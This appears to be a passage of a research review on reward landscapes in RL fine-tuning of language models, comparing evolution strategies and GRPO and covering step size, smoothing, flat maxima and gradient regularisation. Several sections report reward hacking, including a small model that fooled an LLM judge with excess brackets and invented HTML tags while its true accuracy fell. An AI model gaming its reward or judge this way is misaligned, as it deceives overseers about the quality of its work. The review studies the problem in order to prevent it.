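With α = 0.00075, N = 30 and 4 billion weights, the calculated distance is 86.6 after 100 steps and 173.2 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. In the noise-and-curvature model, ES moves uphill by at most α per step on average, or at most 0.075 over the first 100 steps.

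The researchers then moved the starting model along each method's update and tracked its accuracy. In the GRPO direction, accuracy reached its trained level within a very small distance and fell quickly beyond it. In the ES direction, accuracy rose over a distance tens of times longer. This difference between the two directions is direct evidence of anisotropy.

The weight changes from the starting model to the two solutions were nearly perpendicular, but accuracy didn't drop seriously along the straight line between the solutions. According to the theory in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, this is because the random drift separates the solutions mainly along directions that don't affect the task. The test measured accuracy at only three points between the endpoints, so it could have missed a narrow drop.

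Moving the weights in a direction that barely changes one objective can still change another. After all four tasks, the ES model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO's had risen to 78.3%. On a test of instruction following, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Anyone measuring a reward model's landscape should therefore also score some perturbed copies on unrelated abilities.

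Final accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring the landscape because it depends heavily on the training setup. Qiu and colleagues originally reached 66.8% on Countdown using ES with Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 55.1% for PPO and at most 54.2% for GRPO. They used one set of ES settings for every model but tuned the settings for each PPO and GRPO run. On Qwen 3, however, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* found almost no difference on Countdown after 100 ES steps, with 75.1% for ES and 74.5% for GRPO.

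### From a checker to a reward model

Replacing the checker with a reward model could lower or raise the nugget. A learned score might lower the nugget because it might change only slightly when an answer changes from wrong to right, whereas a checker's verdict jumps. But a reward model that scores similar responses very differently would add small-scale variation, which would raise the nugget.

The slope and curvature would also include those of the reward model's error. Scoring the same 300 directions with both the reward model and the true objective would show at which distances the two rank the directions alike. This comparison is relevant to Qiu and colleagues' report that ES is less prone than reinforcement learning to reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the designers wanted. They attribute this to ES optimising a distribution of nearby models, which they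 argue is harder to hack than a single model. The explanation is plausible if the reward model overrates only narrow regions of weight space. But if an overrated region is wider than the perturbations, most of the perturbed copies will lie inside it, and ES can exploit it too.

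## Use the measurement to choose how to optimise

The correlation length is a natural guide to how far an optimiser should move in one update, and on an idealised landscape the two are exactly related.

### How far to step

Suppose the values of J follow a Gaussian distribution with variance V, and the correlation between two points a distance d apart is exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)). Suppose also that the current policy's score equals the landscape's average, the gradient there has length g, and the optimiser moves a distance t along it.

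The slope in any one direction has variance V/ℓ², and its covariance with the value at distance t is V(t/ℓ²) exp(−t²/(2ℓ²)). On a Gaussian landscape, the best prediction of the change is g times the covariance divided by the variance:

expected gain = g t exp(−t²/(2ℓ²)).

Over short distances t, the gain is close to gt, as on a straight slope. Further out, the starting slope predicts the surface less and less well. The gain is largest at t = ℓ, where it is 0.61gℓ, and falls to 0.03gℓ by t = 3ℓ. ℓ can be calculated from the random walk using the earlier conversion, ℓ = η√(τ/2).

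In training, a step of ℓ is usually much too long, because a trained policy is far above the landscape's average. If it is h above average, the expected gain becomes

(h + gt) exp(−t²/(2ℓ²)) − h.

Moving away from an unusually high point tends to lose height. With V = ℓ = 1, a policy two standard deviations above average (h = 2) and a slope of g = 1, the best step is 0.41, which gains 0.22 on average. A step of 1 loses 0.18 on average. Near a peak, where g is small, the best step is about gℓ²/h. This is gradient ascent with a learning rate of ℓ²/h, so the best learning rate falls as the policy climbs.

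Training also departs from the formula in other ways:

- The optimiser has only an estimate of the gradient. If the estimate makes an angle with cosine c to the true gradient, cg replaces g. With c = 0.1, the best step in the example falls from 0.41 to 0.05.
- On an anisotropic landscape, ℓ has to be the length along the update. In the earlier example with ten sensitive directions in a million, using the random-direction length would make the step 316 times too long.
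- Real rewards have limits. With 100 equally sensitive directions, the formula promises a gain of six standard deviations from one step of length ℓ. An accuracy that averages 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points has room for only five.

It is safer to treat ℓ as an upper limit and then test a few real updates at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times their normal length.

The test should use the true objective where possible, because a rough reward model can distort the result. In the earlier invented landscape, J has a correlation length of 1 and the reward model's small error has a correlation length of 0.1. From an average point, the proxy's expected gain peaks at a step of about 0.12, dips, and then rises to a higher peak at 1. A search that lengthens the step until the proxy stops rising would stop at 0.12, where only 29% of the proxy's gain comes from J. At a step of 1, all of the gain comes from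 J, and J gains five times as much as it does at 0.12.

### Updates that don't shrink

The best step size shrinks as the slope flattens. Plain gradient ascent shortens its steps automatically, but an optimiser that rescales its scores may not. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) shows how failing to shorten the steps can ruin ES with a small population.

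This version of ES scores pairs of copies, θ + σε and θ − σε, and uses the difference between the two scores. With only two pairs, the usual normalisation always gives one positive and one negative number of equal size, however large the original gap was. A difference caused by one lucky answer therefore moves the weights as far as one caused by a steep slope.

Cho and Han trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights on school mathematics and on question classification, using two pairs per update. With normalisation, accuracy collapsed towards zero in all six combinations of model and task. No run collapsed without it, and accuracy improved in every combination except the smallest model on mathematics. Only the normalisation changed, so the comparison is good evidence that it caused the collapse, though it covers only three random seeds and populations of two.

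They also give a measurement to make before training. If the reward is right or wrong, both copies in a pair may get the same number of answers right, and the pair then contributes nothing. For B questions and a model with accuracy p, the chance of a tie is about

1/√(4πB p(1 − p)(1 − r)),

where r is the correlation between the two copies' results on the same question. In tests with 200 pairs on each of 12 combinations of model size and batch size, this formula was off by 0.02 on average. Ties occurred in 12.5% to 49.5% of pairs, so five pairs were always enough for a 95% chance of at least one usable difference.

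A reward model produces continuous scores, so ties should be rare. They can still occur under greedy decoding when a perturbation changes none of the responses.

### Smooth the objective before climbing it

ES also changes the surface. Since it averages over perturbed copies, it climbs

J_σ(θ) = E[J(θ + σε)],

where ε is standard normal noise. J_σ has a gradient even where J jumps. Cho and Han quote a bound of 2/σ² on how fast that gradient can change, but the bound is too pessimistic to set a learning rate. For σ = 0.001 it is two million, which would rule out the learning rates of 0.0001 to 0.001 that work in practice. They suggest that the average curvature matters more than the worst case.

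Smoothing helps when the reward model's error is rougher than the true objective. In one dimension, averaging a landscape with variance V and correlation length ℓ over noise of size σ lengthens ℓ to √(ℓ² + 2σ²) and reduces the variance of the slope to

Vℓ/(ℓ² + 2σ²)^(3/2).

In the invented landscape, J has variance 1 and the error E has variance 0.05. Smoothing with σ = 0.2 cuts the slope variance of E from 5 to 0.19, but that of J only from 1 to 0.89, so the ratio of E's slope variance to J's drops from 5 to about 0.2.

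With many weights, the perturbation's total length, R = σ√D, matters more than σ. On the idealised landscape, the values of two copies perturbed from the same point have correlation exp(−R²/ℓ²). Averaging over many copies keeps only what their values have in common, so it multiplies the landscape's variance by the same factor. The table applies this to J and E.

| Perturbation length R | Variance of J left | Variance of E left | Cosine between the gradients of the smoothed proxy and J |
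|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 37% | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 1.8% | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 0.01% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0% | 1.00 |

A perturbation length between the two correlation lengths removes nearly all of the error and little of the signal. At R = 2, the direction is still right, but the slope shrinks to 13% of its original size while the evaluation noise stays the same, so ES would need far more evaluations to find the direction.

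Smoothing does harm when the error E is smoother than J. In the earlier variant where E has the same variance as J and a correlation length of 10, smoothing with R = 2 removes most of J, leaves E almost intact and lowers the cosine from 0.995 to 0.81. Choosing R well therefore requires some scores from the true objective.

Smoothing can also change which peak is highest. For example, a one-dimensional landscape might have a bell-shaped peak of height 2 and width 0.1 and, some distance away, a hill of height 1 and width 1. Averaging with σ = 0.2 lowers the peak to 0.89 and the hill to 0.98. The smoothed objective that ES optimises is then highest on the hill, although the original peak is twice as high. If the final policy will run without perturbations, it makes sense to score the unperturbed policy during training and to reduce σ near the end.

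### Smoothing through random actions

A stochastic policy smooths the objective over actions instead of weights. Wang and colleagues (2024) compare this smoothing to the spread of heat. In their analysis, the average value of the action in any one state satisfies the heat equation as a function of the action's mean and variance.

The strong maximum principle, a property of that equation, rules out some false peaks. Unless the average is constant nearby, some slightly different mean with a slightly smaller variance does better. So in a single state, training that adjusts both the mean and the variance can stop at a strict local maximum only when the policy has become deterministic. The result doesn't extend to a network that acts in many states, because a change that helps in one state may hurt in another, so Wang and colleagues don't guarantee that training finds a good policy.

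Reducing randomness during training amounts to running the heat equation backwards, which is unstable. Fine structure that the noise had smoothed out reappears, and small errors in the smoothed surface can lead to very different final policies.

In the earlier experiment with a one-legged robot, Wang and colleagues tried standard deviations of 0.005, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, with five random seeds each. Training was stable and successful at 0.05 and 0.5, so a rough choice was good enough. The deterministic landscape was fractal around the initial policy but smooth around the trained one, so a correlation length measured before training would have made the later stages look much harder than they were.

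Their other main example is a flying robot with two propellers that must push equally hard. Its motion isn't chaotic, but the slightest imbalance makes it flip, so the best policy is a spike on the landscape. When they started training at the best policy, the reward collapsed after one epoch and never recovered. They conclude that averaging over the policy's random actions had removed the spike. An overly large update or a noisy gradient could also move a policy off a spike. To tell these explanations apart, one could score the random policy at many parameter settings around the best one and check whether a peak remains.

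### Entropy and exact gradients

In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) studied what difficulty remains in policy optimisation without noisy gradients, which are often blamed for poor results. The policy controlled movement on a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another. The grid was small enough that they could compute the gradient exactly, which removed the noise.

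About a quarter of the random starts still ended at the worse reward. The landscape there was very flat, and on the straight line to the better solution the reward fell before rising again. The researchers then added a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are, and gradually removed it during training. With this change, no run ended at the worse reward.

This is strong evidence that the shape of the landscape can cause failure by itself. The entropy bonus must have worked by changing that shape. The usual explanation, that a more random policy samples more of the environment, doesn't apply here because an exact gradient needs no samples. On the line between the two solutions, the valley disappeared when the policy was more random and the objective included the bonus.

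Ahmed and colleagues also trained simulated robots with linear policies, fixing the randomness of the actions at different levels. On two robots, Hopper and Walker, policies with more randomness reached higher rewards sooner. The evidence for smoothing is less direct here because the randomness also changes which states the robot visits and how noisy the gradient is, although they used large batches to limit the noise. They describe the smoothing as qualitative and say it depends on the environment.

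Ahmed and colleagues also introduced a version of the earlier two-sided probe that uses many random directions. They classify a point as a likely local maximum if the reward falls on both sides in every direction sampled. In networks with hundreds of weights, the largest and smallest curvatures found this way were close to the true extremes. Ahmed and colleagues warn that random directions will miss important ones in larger networks.

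The classification also fails in larger networks. In the evolution strategies paradox, almost every perturbed copy scores below its parent, so the probe would classify the parent as a local maximum even though the parent keeps improving. The slope part of the probe would still show which direction raises the score.

### Cliffs along the gradient

An optimiser can also fail by taking too long a step. In *Cliff Diving* (2022), Sullivan, Terry and colleagues plotted reward surfaces for 27 widely used test environments. They often found cliffs along the policy gradient, where a slightly longer step makes the reward drop sharply. A2C, a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO, often went over these cliffs, while PPO avoided them.

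PPO discourages any single update from changing the policy's action probabilities too much, so this result fits the idea that limiting update size protects against cliffs. But the two algorithms also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limit. A fairer test would reduce A2C's step length until its updates change the policy as little as PPO's. PPO's protection is also incomplete, since Jabs and colleagues found wide spreads in the return after a single PPO update.

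This study and the one by Ahmed and colleagues both used simulated tasks with known rewards, and both predate most current work on training language models with reinforcement learning. They help explain the mechanisms, but they don't measure how often cliffs occur under a learned reward.

### Look for flat maxima

If small weight changes can ruin a policy, it may help to prefer maxima where they don't. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method from image recognition, does this in four steps:

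1. Compute the gradient at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a fixed distance ρ in the direction that lowers the reward fastest.
3. Compute the gradient there.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with that second gradient.

Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, added SAM to PPO on three simulated robots. They then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every action the trained policies took. The table gives average returns over five training runs.

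| Robot | Largest curvature, PPO | Largest curvature, with SAM | Return, PPO | Return, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 15,193 | 276 | 4,758, or 1,469 with noise | 6,523, or 4,949 with noise |
| Hopper | 131 | 81 | 3,217, or 1,467 with noise | 3,766, or 2,312 with noise |
| Walker2D | 7,240 | 272 | 4,883, or 607 with noise | 5,129, or 2,033 with noise |

The SAM policies earned higher returns even without noise, which accounts for part of their lead. But SAM also made them more robust, since they kept a larger share of their return under noise: 76% against 31% on HalfCheetah, 61% against 46% on Hopper, and 40% against 12% on Walker2D.

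It is less certain that flatness was the reason. Part of the difference in curvature may come from how the weights are scaled, as in the earlier uv example, and have nothing to do with the policies' actions. Lee and Yoon offer a theorem connecting flatness to robustness against action errors, but it assumes that the return is exactly constant within some distance of the maximum, which real returns rarely are. It also gives an upper limit on the action errors the policy can tolerate, whereas a guarantee of robustness would need a lower limit.

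In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) applied the same idea to language models trained on problems with checkable answers. GRPO tends to concentrate probability on a few correct solutions. This improves Pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, but can reduce Pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct. *Flat-RLVR* uses SAM for some of the updates to preserve rarer correct solutions.

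On five sets of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 64.8% on Pass@256 with GRPO and 67.3% with the flat version. Pass@1 went from 15.6% to 15.2%. The Pass@256 gain was similar for two variants of GRPO and smaller for a Llama model. Each result comes from three seeds, and many of the confidence intervals overlap. On a programming test, Pass@256 rose from 85.6% to 89.6%, but Pass@1 fell from 56.7% to 54.5%. The untrained model had the highest Pass@256 on that test, at 91.5%.

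The trained model was in a flatter region. Random weight changes raised its loss by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.44 after ordinary GRPO. But the method also adjusts SAM's perturbation distance according to each problem's difficulty and subtracts the mean from the gradient, so the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flatness. The paper's theorem doesn't establish that effect either, because it assumes that SAM's correction outweighs the leftover terms, which is equivalent to assuming the conclusion.

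### Sharp maxima and reward hacking

Neither of those studies used a learned reward, so a maximum in their experiments was a maximum of the intended score. With a reward model, a sharp maximum may instead be an error in the model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward hacking often exploits sharp maxima, and that avoiding them keeps the policy where the reward model is more accurate.

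Their method, gradient regularisation, maximises

J_φ(θ) − γ‖∇J_φ(θ)‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, sharp or flat, so it may seem odd that this penalty favours flat ones. The reason is that training noise keeps the weights moving around the top. If they scatter with variance s² in each direction, the average squared gradient is s² times the sum of the squared curvatures, which is much larger on a sharp peak.

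The argument then moves from weights to responses. For a policy with Gaussian noise and a smooth reward model, a flat maximum limits how often two similar responses get very different scores. Suppose the true reward can differ by at most a between similar responses, and the reward model's scores differ by more than K, with K larger than a. The reward model must be wrong about such a pair. If these pairs make up a share P of those the policy produces, the reward model's loss on human comparisons exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

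2(s(K) − s(a))² P, where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

With K = 2, a = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.013, compared with a total loss of 0.69 for random guessing. The guaranteed harm is small, but the actual harm may be larger. Removing the sharp pairs removes only this source of error, so the reward model may still be inaccurate.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that language doesn't fit these assumptions well. Responses are discrete, and it is hard to define a distance under which nearby responses always deserve similar rewards. In mathematics, for example, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

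The experiments therefore matter more than the theorem. The table shows four, all with Qwen 2.5 models. In the first, a reward model trained on preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano scored responses to general instructions, and GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the results. The other three used GSM8K. In two of these, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with access to the correct answer graded each response, and the table gives the true accuracy. In the last, a program checked the answers.

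| Training | Instructions, 3B: win rate | GSM8K with judge, 0.5B | GSM8K with judge, 1.5B | GSM8K with checker, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

The experiments with a judge give the clearest evidence that gradient regularisation reduces reward hacking, because a program could determine the correct judgement. Without a penalty, the 0.5-billion-weight model learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores kept rising while true accuracy fell, and the gradient grew as the hacking began. Gradient regularisation largely prevented the hacking.

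It also helped slightly when a program checked the answers, which suggests that part of its benefit comes from more stable optimisation. Ackermann and colleagues see mild hacking there too, since the unpenalised model concentrated on the easier reward for correct formatting. The method requires little extra time. In one setup, it increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

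They also tracked a model with a billion weights as it learned to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model as the ground truth. They estimated sharpness from the worst of 32 weight perturbations. As the gradient shrank within each stage of training, sharpness and the reward model's error also fell. This supports the proposed link, but all three could be changing with training time for other reasons.

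A ruggedness measurement could help predict when the penalty will work. In the invented landscape with a rough error, five sixths of the proxy's average squared slope comes from the error, so the penalty acts mainly on the error. With an error of length 10 and the same variance as J, 99% of the average squared slope comes from J, so the penalty mostly hinders real improvement.

### Sharp rewards for images

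*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) measures a learned reward's sharpness more directly, though over images instead of policy weights. It defines sharpness as the largest drop in the reward model's score within a small distance of an image, and approximates this drop by taking one step against the reward's gradient.

They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one reward model and used two others as substitutes for human judgement. During training, sharpness had correlations of −0.80 and −0.67 with the two substitutes' scores. These measurements were taken during a training run, so anything that steadily raised sharpness and lowered quality would produce the same pattern.

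The remedy perturbs both the generated image and the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the reward, then updates the weights using the gradient at the perturbed point. With AlignProp, an existing training method, this raised the training reward from 24.93 to 32.02 and one of the substitute scores from 0.03 to 0.53. Preventing reward hacking alone would probably not have raised the training reward so much, so better optimisation seems to be part of the explanation.

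Gains on newer generators were smaller. The printed training-reward improvements for Stable Diffusion 3 are the same as those for another model, but the Stable Diffusion 3 scores imply gains of only 0.21 to 0.55. Participants in a 17-person study favoured the method, but Kim and Sim say the study was too small for firm conclusions.

The results may not carry over to chatbots. These image methods follow the reward model's gradient through the image, so a sharp reward directly distorts the update, whereas the usual policy gradient for a language model uses only the reward model's score.

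### A flat maximum can still be wrong

Every flatness method can miss reward errors that change gradually over a wide range of policy parameters. If a reward model gives a steady bonus for longer answers, for example, its error may form a broad, gentle hill. A policy at the top would have a small gradient and low sharpness, and random weight changes would barely affect its score. Ackermann and colleagues warn that in such a case their penalty could even cause reward hacking, and watching the gradient would be misleading. They didn't see this happen in their experiments.

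An experimenter can check for a false maximum by scoring the policy and its perturbed copies with the true objective. If the maximum is sharp, small perturbations lower the proxy score but not the true score. If it is broad, small perturbations barely change either score, so the comparison has to include checkpoints from much earlier in training. If the proxy score has risen since then and the true score has fallen, the policy has moved towards a false maximum, even if that maximum is broad.
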